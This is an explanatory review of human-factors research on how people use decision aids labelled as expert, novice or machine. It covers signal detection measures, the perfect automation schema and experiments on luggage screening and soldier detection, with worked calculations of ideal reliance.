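# Expert, novice and machine labels on decision aids, and whether people expect machines to be near-perfect

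## The detection task, the aid and the label

A decision aid gives advice to a person who still has to make the decision. It may be a scanner that marks a suspicious object in a suitcase, or a more experienced colleague who has looked at the same picture. Psychologists in human factors, the study of people at work with machines, have long asked when people follow such advice and when they overrule it. Much depends on how good the advice is, but who or what people think is giving it may also matter. Since the early 2000s, experiments have tried to measure the effect of this perceived source separately. Much of the argument over the results concerns the perfect automation schema, a proposed belief that machines hardly ever err, which would make people rely on a machine at first and stop using it after a mistake.

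Airport luggage screening is one of the standard tasks. In *Is Ignorance Bliss?*, Madhavan had forty undergraduates act as screeners and examine 400 X-ray images of bags cluttered with toys, clothes and personal things. One image in five contained a knife. Each image appeared for four seconds, followed by a line of text saying whether an automated aid had detected a knife. The student then entered an answer and immediately learned whether it was right.

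Each student reads a page of instructions before the first bag. Suppose that one student's page attributes the verdicts to an experienced airport screener, another's to a scanning program, and a third's to a trainee. The pages are otherwise identical. The experimenters wrote all the verdicts beforehand, so every student gets the same advice, good or bad, on each bag. The sentence naming the adviser is the source label, and the word "expert" or "novice" in it is the adviser's pedigree. Madhavan (2005), in *Effects of Information Source, Pedigree and Reliability on Operators' Utilization*, combined the two in a luggage task, with expert and novice versions of both a human and an automated adviser.

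The adviser is made up because a real expert and a real scanner would miss different knives and raise false alarms over different objects, so a student might have good reasons to treat them differently. Giving every student the same verdicts, and randomly assigning the sentence that describes the adviser, removes those reasons. If the "expert" group then follows the advice more often than the "program" group, by more than chance would explain, the sentence caused the difference.

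It is harder to know how participants interpreted the sentence. "A scanning program" may suggest low error rates, but it may also suggest something that never gets tired or that nobody can blame afterwards, and some participants may not believe the sentence. The method therefore isolates the effect of the label but doesn't show which belief produced it, so an experimenter interested in expected accuracy should ask participants about it directly. The label is also nearly all that a student knows about the adviser on the first bag, but by the two-hundredth the student has seen a long run of right and wrong verdicts.

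### Hits, false alarms, sensitivity and criterion

Every answer in the task is one of four types. If the bag holds a knife, the answer "knife" is a hit and "no knife" is a miss. If the bag holds none, "knife" is a false alarm and "no knife" is a correct rejection. The same terms apply to the aid's verdicts. Misses and false alarms have very different consequences at a real checkpoint. Chavaillaz, Schwaninger and colleagues point out in *Some cues are more equal than others* that a missed bomb can bring down an aircraft, while a false alarm sends a harmless bag to a slow search by hand.

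The percentage of correct answers describes a screener poorly, since two people who are equally able to tell bags with knives from bags without can make quite different errors. Signal detection theory, which grew out of research on the senses, separates what a person can see from how readily they say yes. The theory represents each image by a single number, the strength of the evidence that a knife is there. Bags with knives have higher numbers on average, but the numbers vary. In the simplest version, bags with and without knives form two bell curves of equal width. The curves overlap because an umbrella handle can look more like a knife than a real knife does edge-on. The person therefore needs a cut-off, called the criterion. *Beyond detection rate* states that the observer answers "present" when the evidence on a trial exceeds the criterion and "absent" when it does not.

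Sensitivity, written d′ ("d prime"), is the distance between the peaks of the two curves, in standard deviations. At a d′ of 0 the curves coincide and the person is guessing. Bartlett and McCarley (2017), in *Benchmarking Aided Decision Making in a Signal Detection Task*, describe a value of 5 as near perfect. Nobody can observe the curves themselves, so researchers work backwards from the hit rate H and the false alarm rate F:

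d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ × [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve, so 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The number c is the criterion's position relative to the midpoint between the two curves. A person with a negative c readily says "present", while a person with a positive c wants a lot of evidence first.

Suppose one screener catches 77% of the knives and raises a false alarm on 23% of the harmless bags, while another catches 89% of the knives but raises a false alarm on 40% of the harmless bags. Both have a d′ of 1.5, meaning they distinguish bags with knives from harmless bags equally well. They differ only in c, which is 0 for the first screener and about −0.5 for the second.

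People can move the criterion. Sensitivity depends on eyesight, training and image quality, whereas the criterion shifts with the payoffs for the various outcomes, as *Sensitivity to visual features in inattentional blindness* explains. The criterion should also shift with information about what the bag is likely to contain, such as an aid's verdict.

### Compliance, reliance, misuse and disuse

Compliance is agreement with an aid's verdict that the target is present, and reliance is agreement with its verdict that the target is absent. The distinction comes from Meyer's *Conceptual issues in the study of dynamic hazard warnings*, a 2004 analysis of how people respond to warning systems. Chavaillaz and colleagues compute compliance as the share of "present" verdicts after which the person also answers "present", and reliance as the same share for "absent".

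The figures below are invented. They describe one person and 200 bags, half of them with a knife.

| The bag and the person's answer | Aid's verdict: "knife" | Aid's verdict: "no knife" |
|---|---|---|
| Knife in the bag, person answers "knife" | 80 | 4 |
| Knife in the bag, person answers "no knife" | 10 | 6 |
| No knife, person answers "knife" | 5 | 8 |
| No knife, person answers "no knife" | 5 | 82 |
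| Total | 100 | 100 |

The aid is right on 180 of the 200 bags, so its reliability is 90%. Compliance and reliance instead describe how the person responds to the aid. The person answers "knife" after 85 of the aid's 100 "knife" verdicts, so compliance is 85%. The person answers "no knife" after 88 of its 100 "no knife" verdicts, so reliance is 88%.

The person overruled the aid 27 times, correcting a wrong verdict in nine cases and rejecting a right one in eighteen. They finished with 171 correct answers, where copying the aid would have given 180. This is disuse, which means depending on an aid less than its reliability warrants. Misuse means depending on it more than its reliability warrants. If the aid had been right on only 130 bags, and the person could have got 154 right alone, copying every verdict would have lost 24 correct answers. Parasuraman and Riley, in the 1997 review behind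 much of the later use of these terms, described misuse as overreliance that can lead to lapses in monitoring and to biased decisions. They wrote that disuse commonly follows from false alarms.

People can waste good advice by taking too little of it or by failing to tell it from bad advice. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) uses signal detection theory to separate these two failings in people who get advice from AI systems. It counts a hit when someone whose own answer was wrong accepts correct advice, and a false alarm when someone whose own answer was right accepts wrong advice. In the label experiments, hits and false alarms instead describe people's answers about the knife. The person in the table overruled 45% of the aid's wrong verdicts and only 10% of its right ones, which shows some skill at spotting bad advice. But overruling the aid caused more errors than it corrected, because right verdicts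 were nine times as common.

Compliance and reliance rates mean little on their own, because a person who ignores the aid will still agree with it much of the time, as both are often right. Someone who scores 77% alone would agree with about 72% of the verdicts of an aid that scores 90%, without looking at them. The informative measure is the difference in these rates between groups that read different labels.

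There is also no reason to expect compliance and reliance to be equal when knives are rare. If one bag in five contains a knife, and the aid is right on 90% of bags both with and without knives, a "no knife" verdict is correct 97% of the time but a "knife" verdict only 69% of the time. There are so many harmless bags that even a low false-alarm rate produces many false alarms. In the half of Madhavan's task where the aid was 90% reliable, students agreed with 65% of the "knife" verdicts and 85% of the "no knife" verdicts. A sensible screener might also show a gap, so the gap alone doesn't show a special distrust of alarms.

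### How a belief about the aid should move an answer

A short calculation connects the label to the criterion. Assume that half the bags hold a knife, that a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, and that the aid is as accurate on bags with knives as on bags without. Let p be the person's estimate of the probability that the aid is right.

After a "knife" verdict, and before the person considers the image, the odds that the bag holds a knife are p to 1 − p. The image then changes those odds. It multiplies them by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable this evidence would be with a knife in the bag than without one. The person should answer "knife" if a knife is now more likely than not, that is, if

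likelihood ratio × p / (1 − p) > 1

or, in other words, if

likelihood ratio > (1 − p) / p.

After a "no knife" verdict, the threshold is inverted to p / (1 − p). Bartlett and McCarley give the same rule and credit it to Robinson and Sorkin's 1985 contingent criterion model, in which the person's criterion depends on what the aid has just advised. The multiplication is valid only if the person and the aid make their errors independently. If the same umbrella handle fools both of them, the aid's agreement is weaker evidence than the formula implies.

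Suppose a screener has a d′ of 1.5 and believes the aid is right 93% of the time under one label and 77% under another. These numbers are illustrative and do not come from any experiment. At 93%, the threshold is 0.07/0.93, or about 0.075, so the screener should follow the aid and answer "knife" even when the image favours a harmless bag by as much as thirteen to one. At 77%, the threshold is 0.23/0.77, or about 0.30, so the screener should follow the aid only when the image favours a harmless bag by less than about three to one.

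To turn thresholds into error rates, we set the zero of the evidence scale midway between the two bell curves, so that the curve for harmless bags peaks at −0.75 and the curve for knives at +0.75. The likelihood ratio at a point x is then e^(1.5x), and the criterion belongs at ln((1 − p)/p)/1.5, which is −1.72 for the first belief and −0.81 for the second. The false-alarm rate is the share of the harmless-bag curve above the criterion, and the miss rate is the share of the knife curve below it.

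| What the screener believes | Criterion after "knife" | Hits when the verdict is right | False alarms when the verdict is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No aid | 0 | 77% | 23% |
| Aid is right 77% of the time | −0.81 | 94% | 52% |
| Aid is right 93% of the time | −1.72 | 99% | 84% |

The last column shows that when the aid wrongly reports a knife, the screener goes along with the error 84% of the time under one label and 52% of the time under the other. The image and the aid's verdict are the same in both cases. The screener's sensitivity is also the same, since the hits and false alarms in each of the two aided rows give a d′ of 1.5. A label can therefore change how many errors people make, and which ones, without changing the aid's reliability or the person's sensitivity.

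The middle row describes a screener with a d′ of 1.5, who is right 77% of the time alone and believes the aid is equally accurate. Even so, the aid's mistakes should raise the rate of false alarms from 23% to 52%. This is because the screener should follow an equally good second opinion whenever his or her own evidence is weak, as it often is on hard images.

A person who accepts a wrong verdict has therefore not necessarily misused the aid. If the aid is right 93% of the time, a screener who believes this classifies 93.5% of all bags correctly, while a sceptic who puts the figure at 77% classifies 90.8% correctly. The believer does better overall despite making far more false alarms when the aid wrongly reports a knife. If the aid is right only 77% of the time, the sceptic does better, with 83.4% correct compared with 80.3% for the screener who still assumes 93%. Whether a high error rate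 on bad advice amounts to misuse depends on how often the advice is bad, which the experimenter knows but participants have to guess.

The calculation also suggests that a label's effect is largest on wrong "knife" verdicts. With an aid that is truly 93% reliable, compliance would be 98% under the high belief and 91% under the low one, a gap of seven points. On wrong "knife" verdicts alone, the gap is over thirty points. But such an aid gives only about 14 wrong verdicts in 200 bags, and only half of those are false alarms. An experiment with a very reliable aid therefore has few trials on which the label's full effect can appear, and an average over all trials will hide most of it.

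People adjust to an aid's verdict less than the formula says they should. Bartlett and McCarley ran three experiments in which 113 participants in all judged whether speckled images were mostly orange or mostly blue, with help from an aid they were told was right 93% of the time. Participants shifted their criterion toward the aid's verdict only about half as far as they should have, to a c of −0.54 in one direction and 0.60 in the other, when the best values were −1.19 and 1.19. They would have scored better by leaving the decision to whichever was more sensitive, themselves or the aid. If the screener in the illustration also shifted only about half as far as the ideal, the false alarm rates of 84% and 52% would fall to roughly 54% and 36%. The label would still matter, but a good deal less than it would for an ideal screener.

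People may not shift a criterion at all. The data fit about equally well with a cruder account, in which people who disagree with the aid give in a fixed share of the time, however confident they are. Bartlett and McCarley lean toward the shifting criterion, partly because the cruder account fitted only if that share ranged from never to always across people. If a label shifts the criterion, it should have the most effect on ambiguous images and less when the knife, or its absence, is obvious, whereas if it changes how often people give in, it should also affect easy images whenever they disagree with the aid.

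## What the perfect automation schema claims

A screener who expects more of an aid should follow more of its verdicts, including wrong ones. Much of the research on whether people do expect more of a machine goes back to work for the US Army around 2000. In *A Framework of Automation Use*, Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues (2001) wanted to explain why people depend on automated aids too much in some situations and too little in others. They proposed that many people, before working with an automated aid, expect it to perform almost perfectly. They did not yet call this expectation a schema, the psychologist's word for a set of beliefs that people already hold about a kind of thing and apply to each new example.

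The framework builds on a 1996 chapter by Kathleen Mosier and Linda Skitka, who suggested three reasons why people misuse automation. People may take its advice to save effort, treat the computer as an authority, or feel less responsible when a machine shares the work. The schema comes directly from the authority hypothesis, which holds that people believe an automated system is more reliable, so they trust it more and follow its decisions.

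Dzindolet and colleagues thought this was only half the explanation, because an aid's reliability means little without something to compare it with. They pointed to experiments by Lee and Moray in the early 1990s, in which people ran a simulated orange juice plant and could operate each part by hand or leave it to automation. How much people used the automation depended on how good they thought it was compared with themselves.

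### Perceived utility

A bias toward automation raises a person's estimate of the aid's accuracy, and self-serving bias raises the person's estimate of his or her own. The person then compares the two inflated estimates, and the result is the aid's perceived utility. For self-serving bias, Dzindolet and colleagues drew on social psychology studies that had found that people exaggerate their share of a group's work and overestimate how many tasks they can finish in a given time.

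The framework is stated in words, but a formula makes its consequences easier to see. Let A be the number of correct answers the aid would give in 200 trials, and S the number the person would give alone. Let b and s be the numbers of extra correct answers that the person wrongly credits to the aid and to themselves, respectively.

perceived utility = (A + b) − (S + s) = (A − S) + (b − s)

Suppose the aid would get 150 right and the person 160. If the person overrates the aid by 30 and their own ability by 10, the aid looks better by 10 when it is really worse by 10, and misuse is likely. Now suppose the aid would get 180 right and the person still 160, but the person overrates the aid by 5 and their own ability by 30. The aid looks worse by 5 when it is really better by 20, and disuse is likely. The two biases have opposite effects, so people can expect a great deal of a machine and still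 prefer their own judgement.

Dzindolet and colleagues also inferred that making an aid more reliable will not increase its use unless people come to think it is better than they are. They used this to explain why Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh found in 1993 that people overrelied on a monitoring system whether it was right 87.5% or 56.25% of the time. The explanation works if people thought both versions were better than themselves, but it would be surprising if they believed this about one that was wrong nearly half the time.

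The comparison also makes more sense when a person must either do the whole task alone or leave it all to the aid. When the aid only gives a second opinion on each image, the person can use both judgments. Even an aid with a perceived utility of zero, like the equally accurate one in the earlier calculation, is then worth following when the image is unclear.

The framework also includes influences other than perceived utility. People may keep a task because they like to feel in control, or because they think they ought to earn a reward by their own work. Someone who thinks the aid is better may feel dispensable and make less effort, particularly when tired or busy with other tasks. Heavy penalties for failure should make people work harder and use the aid less. How much people depend on an aid is therefore a poor measure of how accurate they expect it to be.

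### Bias toward automation and automation bias

Dzindolet and colleagues distinguished their bias toward automation from Mosier and Skitka's automation bias in a footnote. Bias toward automation is an expectation that the machine will make fewer errors than a human, while automation bias is a habit of using the machine's advice as a shortcut instead of looking for information oneself. They added that people would probably take the same shortcut with a human's advice, so the habit needn't involve any belief about machines.

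An experiment by Skitka, in *Automation*, a report for NASA, shows that people who obey an aid's wrong instructions do not necessarily think it is nearly infallible. Forty of her eighty students flew simulated flights with an automated aid that told them when to press various buttons. She told them that the aid could be wrong but that their other instruments were always accurate. On six occasions the aid gave an instruction that the instruments contradicted, and on average the students followed 3.92 of the six. Yet when she asked them after the last flight how often the aid's instructions had been correct, their average answer was about 82%, when the true figure was 94%. They may have expected more of the aid at the start, since she did not ask for estimates then.

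### Four claims that can fail separately

The perfect automation schema combines claims about what people expect, how they act at first and how they react to a mistake, and each claim could be true without the others.

| Claim | What would count against it |
|---|---|
| People forecast near-perfect performance from a machine | Before any experience, they forecast many errors |
| They forecast worse performance from a human | They forecast as few errors, or fewer, from a human doing the same task |
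| The high forecast raises initial compliance and reliance | People who forecast few errors agree with the aid's early verdicts no more than people who forecast many |
| An error costs a machine more trust than it costs a human | The same error lowers trust in both equally, or lowers trust in the human more |

Only forecasts made before people use the aid test the schema's claim about expectations. *Calibrating workers' trust in intelligent automated systems* limits the assumption of perfection to people who have neither seen the machine work nor otherwise learned about its abilities. After a few dozen trials, people's estimates of the aid's accuracy reflect what they have seen as well as what they expected. People who have used an imperfect aid often underestimate it, and *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* attributes this to the schema too, arguing that people who expect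 perfection give errors too much weight. That may be right, but it means that high estimates before the task and low estimates after it can both be counted as evidence for the schema.

"Near-perfect" is also vague. In the forecasts usually cited for the schema, reported by Dzindolet and colleagues, people expected an automated aid to make about 14 errors in 200 trials and a human aid to make about 46. An error rate of 7% is good on a hard visual task, but nobody would call a lift nearly perfect if it failed on one trip in fourteen. The claim that people expect machines to outperform humans is easier to test because it needs no cut-off for "near-perfect", though the result depends on which human people have in mind.

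An experimenter testing whether the forecast raises initial dependence needs people's forecasts of their own errors as well as the aid's. If people expect 14 errors from the machine and 10 from themselves, the aid's perceived utility is negative, so low dependence wouldn't show that expectations have no effect. The link between trust and action may also depend on whether the partner is a human or a machine. In simulated process control, *The dynamics of trust* found that trust in a partner was related to task allocation in the same way for human and automated partners, but less strongly for human ones. The same change in trust might therefore change behaviour less when the partner is human.

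The claim about errors is the easiest to test badly, because trust in a machine can fall more than trust in a human simply because people expected more of the machine. Suppose people expect a machine to be right 95% of the time and a human 75%, and both turn out to be right 85% of the time. People who learn this will lower their estimate for the machine by ten points and raise their estimate for the human by ten, and both estimates will then be correct. *Challenging presumed technological superiority when working with (artificial) colleagues* (Rieger, Roesler and Manzey, 2022) describes a stronger pattern, in which a failure pushes trust in the machine below trust in the human. If both advisers have the same record, correcting a high expectation can't by itself produce this reversal.

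### Why a machine's mistake might cost more

Madhavan and Wiegmann (2007), in *Similarities and differences between human–human and human–automation trust*, traced the difference to what people believe about the two kinds of adviser. People think machines are invariant, meaning that they do the same thing in the same way every time, but know that humans are fallible. Hobbs, Lyons and colleagues (2022), in *Space Trusted Autonomy Readiness Levels*, also write that people see automation as more invariant than humans and are more sensitive to its errors. They mention a pilot who thought that one mistake would probably lead pilots to switch a system off. This remark is consistent with the idea but doesn't test it, because the pilot was not comparing the system with a human colleague.

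An example with invented numbers shows why invariance matters. Suppose a person gives a first impression the same weight as ten earlier verdicts. A machine expected to be right 95% of the time starts with 9.5 correct out of ten, and a human expected to be right 80% of the time starts with 8 out of ten. One mistake takes the machine to 9.5 out of 11, or 86%, and the human to 8 out of 11, or 73%. The machine loses about nine points and the human about seven, so high expectations alone make very little difference to how much an error lowers the person's estimate.

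Now suppose the person thinks that a machine is either sound, and right 99% of the time, or faulty, and right 60% of the time. The person is 90% sure that this one is sound, so its expected accuracy is again about 95%. A sound machine errs on 1% of trials and a faulty one on 40%, so a mistake is strong evidence of a fault. After one mistake, the probability that the machine is sound falls from 90% to 18%, and its expected accuracy falls by 28 points to 67%, below the human's 73%. The person now trusts the machine less than the human, which is the crossover that Rieger and colleagues describe.

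This example depends mostly on the all-or-none belief that a machine either works or doesn't. People might hold this belief without expecting much of machines in general, or expect a great deal of machines without holding it. Questionnaire research gives some support for separating the two, since *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* reports only low correlations between high expectations and all-or-none beliefs.

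The same arithmetic implies a fast recovery. Three correct verdicts after the mistake would bring the machine back to about 80%, slightly ahead of the human, because a faulty machine would be unlikely to get many right in a row. If trust stays low through a long run of correct verdicts, invariance alone doesn't explain it. People who expect near-perfection might also remember the mistake and overlook the successes. *Exploring the effect of automation failure on the human's trustworthiness* describes them as paying too much attention to a machine's errors.

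### The competence account

The main rival explanation is that people judge machines and humans in the same way, using the label to guess how good an adviser is at the task. "Scanning program" may suggest consistency, while "experienced airport screener" suggests years of practice and "trainee" suggests neither. On this explanation, people will rate a machine above a person they presume to be less competent, but they can also rate a human expert above a machine.

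This account easily explains the original forecasts. The human aid in that comparison was the previous participant in the experiment, who had no claim to expertise. The forecast of 46 errors may therefore reflect what people think of an untrained stranger at a hard visual task, and very little of what they think of human advisers in general.

The two explanations overlap, because the authority hypothesis also treats the computer as a kind of expert. Rieger and colleagues reasoned this way when they predicted that the schema would be stronger for artificial intelligence than for an ordinary decision support system, since people would presume the AI to be more expert. The explanations differ on whether the word "machine" has any effect once presumed expertise is equal. If the schema is right, people should still expect fewer errors from an expert machine than from an equally expert human, and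 punish its mistakes more. If only competence matters, people should expect about as many errors from each and punish their mistakes about equally. An experiment can distinguish between these predictions by presenting both human and machine advisers as either experts or novices, as Madhavan did in her luggage task.

The competence account has a weakness too, because no result can count against it unless researchers measure presumed competence separately. Whenever people trust a human more than a machine, its supporters can say that people presumed the human to be more competent. Some results also suggest that trust depends on more than competence. In a task about choosing a route for a military convoy, *Who's the real expert here?* found that people trusted the human adviser more, and that only a large gap in pedigree reversed this. Pedigree affected trust, as the competence account requires,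 but so did being human. In a task about loans, Rieger and colleagues asked about reliability and trust separately. Their participants rated a human expert and two computer systems as about equally reliable, but still trusted the human more.

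## Soldier detection: forecasts, and choices that contradict them

The forecasts of 14 and 46 errors come from Mary Dzindolet of Cameron University and her colleagues, psychologists who hoped to help the US Army prevent friendly fire. Engineers had designed two combat identification systems, which send a microwave or laser signal toward a possible target and identify it as a friend if the signal comes back. Such a system only helps if gunners give its answer the right weight. The psychologists studied this problem by giving students the simpler task of spotting a soldier in a photograph.

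Each student saw about 200 slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an army post in Oklahoma. About half the slides contained one soldier, and camouflage made some soldiers much harder to find than others. Each slide stayed on screen for about three quarters of a second. The student then said whether it contained a soldier and rated his or her confidence on a five-point scale.

Some students heard that the aid was a computer routine, the "contrast detector", that would scan each photograph for contrasts that suggested a human being. Others heard that the aid would show them the previous participant's decisions.

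### The forecasts

Before the first slide, Dzindolet and colleagues asked students how many errors their aid would make in the coming 200 trials. The instructions had warned that the aid, human or automated, was not perfect. On average, students expected 14.19 errors from the contrast detector and 46.17 from the previous participant, or about 93% and 77% correct. They expected even the human to do better than coin tossing, which would produce about 100 errors. Older research had led the group to expect less optimism about the machine. They cited work from 1973 in which people started out with a low opinion of automation.

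The human in this comparison was another student with no training in spotting camouflage, and students might have answered quite differently about an experienced army scout.

Students' average forecast for the machine was high but not perfect. Because the instructions had ruled out a perfect aid, the forecast doesn't show whether students would otherwise have assumed one. Students may also have disagreed widely, since the average would still be about 14 errors if five students in six expected 5 and the sixth expected 60.

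### Choosing between one's own answers and the aid's

Dzindolet, Pierce and colleagues (2002) reported three experiments with nearly 275 students, each of whom took part in only one. The 2001 army report describes this research from a manuscript the same four authors submitted for publication in 1999. The students who made the forecasts expected to see the aid's verdict before answering. In the second and third experiments, students saw the verdict only after they had answered and rated their confidence. This order removed automation bias, because students couldn't use the verdict as a shortcut when answering.

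After the last slide, some of these students learned how many errors they and the aid had made. The experimenters then offered 50 cents in cafeteria coupons for every correct decision on ten randomly chosen trials. Each student chose whether to be paid for their own decisions or the aid's, and explained the choice in writing. A student who cared only about coupons should have picked whichever had the better record, so the choice was meant to show how useful students thought the aid was.

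Dzindolet and colleagues report that most students chose to rely on themselves rather than the aid, including 81% of those who had learned that the aid had performed far better than they had. In a related experiment by Moes, Knox, Pierce and Beck, presented in 1999, 67% of students turned down an automated aid after learning that it had made half as many errors as they had over 200 trials.

Students who chose to be paid for their own answers rather than the aid's gave up little money. Suppose a student had made 40 errors in 200 trials and the aid had made 20. Out of ten answers, the student could expect eight to be correct, worth $4.00, and the aid nine, worth $4.50. The expected loss was therefore about fifty cents in cafeteria coupons, and some students may have accepted that to be paid for their own work. Dzindolet and colleagues predicted that bigger rewards or penalties would have reduced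 the disuse. But their own framework implies the opposite, because in it high stakes make people put in more effort and use automation less.

The students' written reasons suggest that they considered more than accuracy. Nearly a quarter of the participants in one experiment said that they trusted the aid less than themselves, a reason the framework predicts. Among students who had learned that the aid made about as many errors as they did, 71% explained that they would not earn more by relying on it, although they would not have earned less either. Dzindolet and colleagues suggested that choosing oneself gives an illusion of control. Of the students with a human aid, 44% cited a moral obligation to rely on themselves, compared with 17% of those with an automated aid.

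In *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse*, Beck, Dzindolet and Pierce (2002) distinguish appraisal errors from action errors. People make an appraisal error when they misjudge how good the aid or their own work is, and an action error when they knowingly pick the option with the worse expected outcome. A student who has seen the two error counts, believes them and still turns down the better record has made an action error, but might have an accurate view of the machine. So the 81% figure is good evidence that people like to rely on themselves, but weak evidence about how many errors they expect from a machine.

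In the 2002 paper, students reported favouring automated aids over human ones, yet showed more disuse of the automated aids. Moral obligation can't explain this, because students mentioned it more often with human aids, which should have led to more disuse of the human aids. Dzindolet and colleagues explained the discrepancy by assuming that people hold a "perfect automation" schema and so turn against a machine once they see it make a mistake.

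This explanation is plausible, and the forecasts give it some support, since a student who expected 14 errors is easier to disappoint than one who expected 46. But correcting a high expectation would not by itself make students think less of the machine than of an equally accurate human. To explain its results, the 2002 paper assumed a stronger reaction. In its next experiments, published in 2003, the group looked more directly at how people react when they see an aid err.

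People's preference for themselves can change, though. Dzindolet and colleagues describe an experiment from 2000 in which feedback about the contrast detector's superior performance reduced disuse, whether it came after each trial, at the end, or both. Liang, Sloane and colleagues (2022), in *Adapting to the algorithm*, told participants how accurate an algorithm was and used feedback and training to let them assess their own skill. Across three experiments, comparing the algorithm's accuracy with their own encouraged people to rely on it selectively. The Cameron students couldn't be selective in their final choice, because they had to take the aid's answers on all ten trials or on none.

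### Advice before the answer

The results were very different when the aid gave its verdict before the student answered. In *Predicting misuse and disuse of combat identification systems* (Dzindolet, 2001), 91 students looked at 226 of the Fort Sill slides. Some worked alone, and the others had a contrast detector that was right about 60%, 75% or 90% of the time. Students with an aid learned early on how reliable it was. The detector displayed the word "present" with a red circle if it found a soldier and "absent" with a green circle if it didn't. The next screen asked for the student's decision. Students had no time limit and were told that the two types of error were equally serious.

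The probability of an error was .27 when the aid was wrong and .13 when it was right. Dzindolet took the first number as a measure of misuse and the second as a measure of disuse, and concluded that misuse was more prevalent at every level of reliability. The 2001 army report compares this result with the final choices and attributes the difference to automation bias. On this view, people rely on advice they receive before deciding, but prefer their own judgment after committing to an answer.

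The timing may well matter, but this comparison can't show that, because the experiments also measured dependence differently. One counted errors on individual slides, where a student could follow the aid when unsure and ignore it otherwise. The other asked for a single all-or-nothing decision about coupons after the work was over. A better test would keep the measure the same and change only the timing, by letting people answer, showing them the aid's verdict, and then letting them revise.

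Bartlett and McCarley cite 2006 experiments by Wiegmann and colleagues in which people depended on an aid to a similar degree whether its cue came before or after the image. If the timing of advice does have an effect, it is probably because people have already committed to an answer when the advice arrives.

### What the error rates imply

The bigger problem is that the difference between .27 and .13 does not establish the claimed misuse. Anyone who uses an informative aid sensibly will make more errors when it is wrong. The ideal screener's false alarms, for example, rose from 23% to 52% when an equally good aid wrongly reported a knife. If the aid's mistakes are no more common on hard slides than on easy ones, only a person who ignores it completely will do equally well whether it is right or wrong. The difference therefore shows that students gave the aid's verdicts some weight. To tell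 whether they gave them too much, we need to know how big the difference should have been.

The criterion model can answer this. Under the same assumptions as in the luggage example, and with p again standing for the reliability that the student attributes to the aid, the best criterion lies ln(p/(1 − p))/d′ away from the midpoint, in the direction that favours the aid's verdict. This gives

error rate when the aid is right = Φ(−d′/2 − ln(p/(1 − p))/d′)

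error rate when the aid is wrong = Φ(−d′/2 + ln(p/(1 − p))/d′)

where Φ is the reverse of z and turns a position on the bell curve back into a proportion. *Calculating Optimal d’ for Aided Conditions*, a supplement to a later study of aid use, gives a more general version that allows the aid's hit rate and false-alarm rate to differ.

Setting these rates to .13 and .27 and solving gives a d′ of about 1.74 and a p of about 0.61. The students' errors look like those of people who would be wrong on 19% of slides when working alone and who think the aid is right 61% of the time. That is almost exactly the right amount of trust in the 60% aid but far too little in the other two, as the table shows for an ideal user with the same d′.

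| Aid's reliability | Ideal error rate when the aid is right | Ideal error rate when the aid is wrong | Ideal error rate overall | Overall error rate implied by .13 and .27 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 14% | 26% | 18.6% | 18.6% |
| 75% | 7% | 41% | 15.1% | 16.5% |
| 90% | 2% | 65% | 8.0% | 14.4% |

With a 90% aid, the ideal user errs on 65% of the slides where the aid is wrong, more than twice as often as the students did, but is still much more accurate overall. A student who erred on 13% of slides when the aid was right and 27% when it was wrong would do worse than someone who copied the aid without looking at the slides, who would be wrong 10% of the time.

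Counting errors leads to the same conclusion. Over 226 slides, an aid that is 90% reliable is right on about 203 and wrong on about 23. With an error rate of .13 when the aid is right and .27 when it is wrong, this student makes about 26 errors on the first group and about 6 on the second. Following the aid would therefore have prevented most of this student's mistakes. Comparing only the two error rates hides this, because it ignores how rarely the aid is wrong.

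This calculation is rough. The .27 and .13 are averages over the three groups, and students with different aids may have behaved somewhat differently. But according to the army report, students did not rely more on the more reliable aids, so the rates probably didn't vary much. The researchers also calculated error rates from students' confidence ratings. Their measure amounts to the probability that a student, given one slide with a soldier and one without, would have been more confident of a soldier on the slide without one. Solving the equations for that measure lowers the implied trust in the aid from 61% to about 56%. And if the aid made more of its mistakes on hard slides, some of the difference between .27 and .13 would come from the slides, and students would have depended on the aid even less.

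So the result that the group interpreted as overuse looks more like disuse, at least for the two more reliable aids. The students seem to have been about right with the 60% aid.

The same calculation helps interpret the forecasts. A student working alone who is wrong on 19% of slides would make 38 errors in 200, and the version based on confidence ratings gives about 54. The forecast of 46 errors for the previous participant falls between the two. Students may have had a realistic idea of how hard the task was for people like them, but they had very little to go on when they guessed about the machine.

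Loft (2023), in *Automated decision aids*, found the same pattern of errors in a later study with an unaided comparison group. Participants had to detect conflicts between aircraft in an air traffic control task. Those with an aid were more accurate than people working without one when the aid was correct, and made more errors when it was incorrect. Any real use of the advice would have this effect, so the result is little help in judging whether they used it too much.

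*Automated decision aids* also used choices and response times to examine how the advice influenced decisions. It fitted a model in which people gather evidence until they have enough to answer. Participants mostly treated an aid of low reliability as an adviser, but they counted a highly reliable aid's advice directly as evidence for an answer. This direct influence was greater in people who reported more trust. Trust therefore seems to affect how people use an aid, and people do respond to reliability in some way, even if the Cameron students appeared not to.

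### How far people fall short with good aids

To say that people use an aid too little, researchers need to know how well those people could have done with it. Benchmark studies measure a person's sensitivity without the aid, calculate the best performance that person could reach with it, and compare that with the person's actual performance.

In the experiments by Bartlett and McCarley, participants played geologists sorting a fictional mineral into orange and blue strains. They knew that the aid was right 93% of the time, and they learned after every trial whether their answer was correct. Working alone, they were right on about 84% of trials. The aid raised their accuracy to about 90%, but they would have reached 93% by copying it. Under the criterion model, the best use of both their own judgment and the aid would have given them about 95%.

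In two of the three experiments, the aid also showed a number with each verdict, and a higher number meant that the verdict was more likely to be correct. Ideally, people would have relied on the aid when the number was high and on their own eyes when it was low. But the numbers brought no detectable benefit. The aid raised d′ by 0.48 in the first experiment, which had the numbers, and by 0.55 in the second, which didn't. It raised d′ by 0.58 in the third, which had the numbers and a running score that added five points for each correct answer and subtracted five for each error.

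These participants shifted their criterion by only about half the ideal amount, which would have been correct for someone who believed that the aid was right about 77% of the time. The Cameron students happened to forecast the same accuracy for an untrained peer. The participants may still have believed the 93% figure they had read for the aid but not known how much it should change their answers, which is hard to work out.

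*Identifying Inefficient Strategies in Automation-Aided Signal Detection* (2022) calls this habit of shifting too little "sluggish". If people are sluggish, their losses should be greatest with the best aids, because those aids require the biggest shifts.

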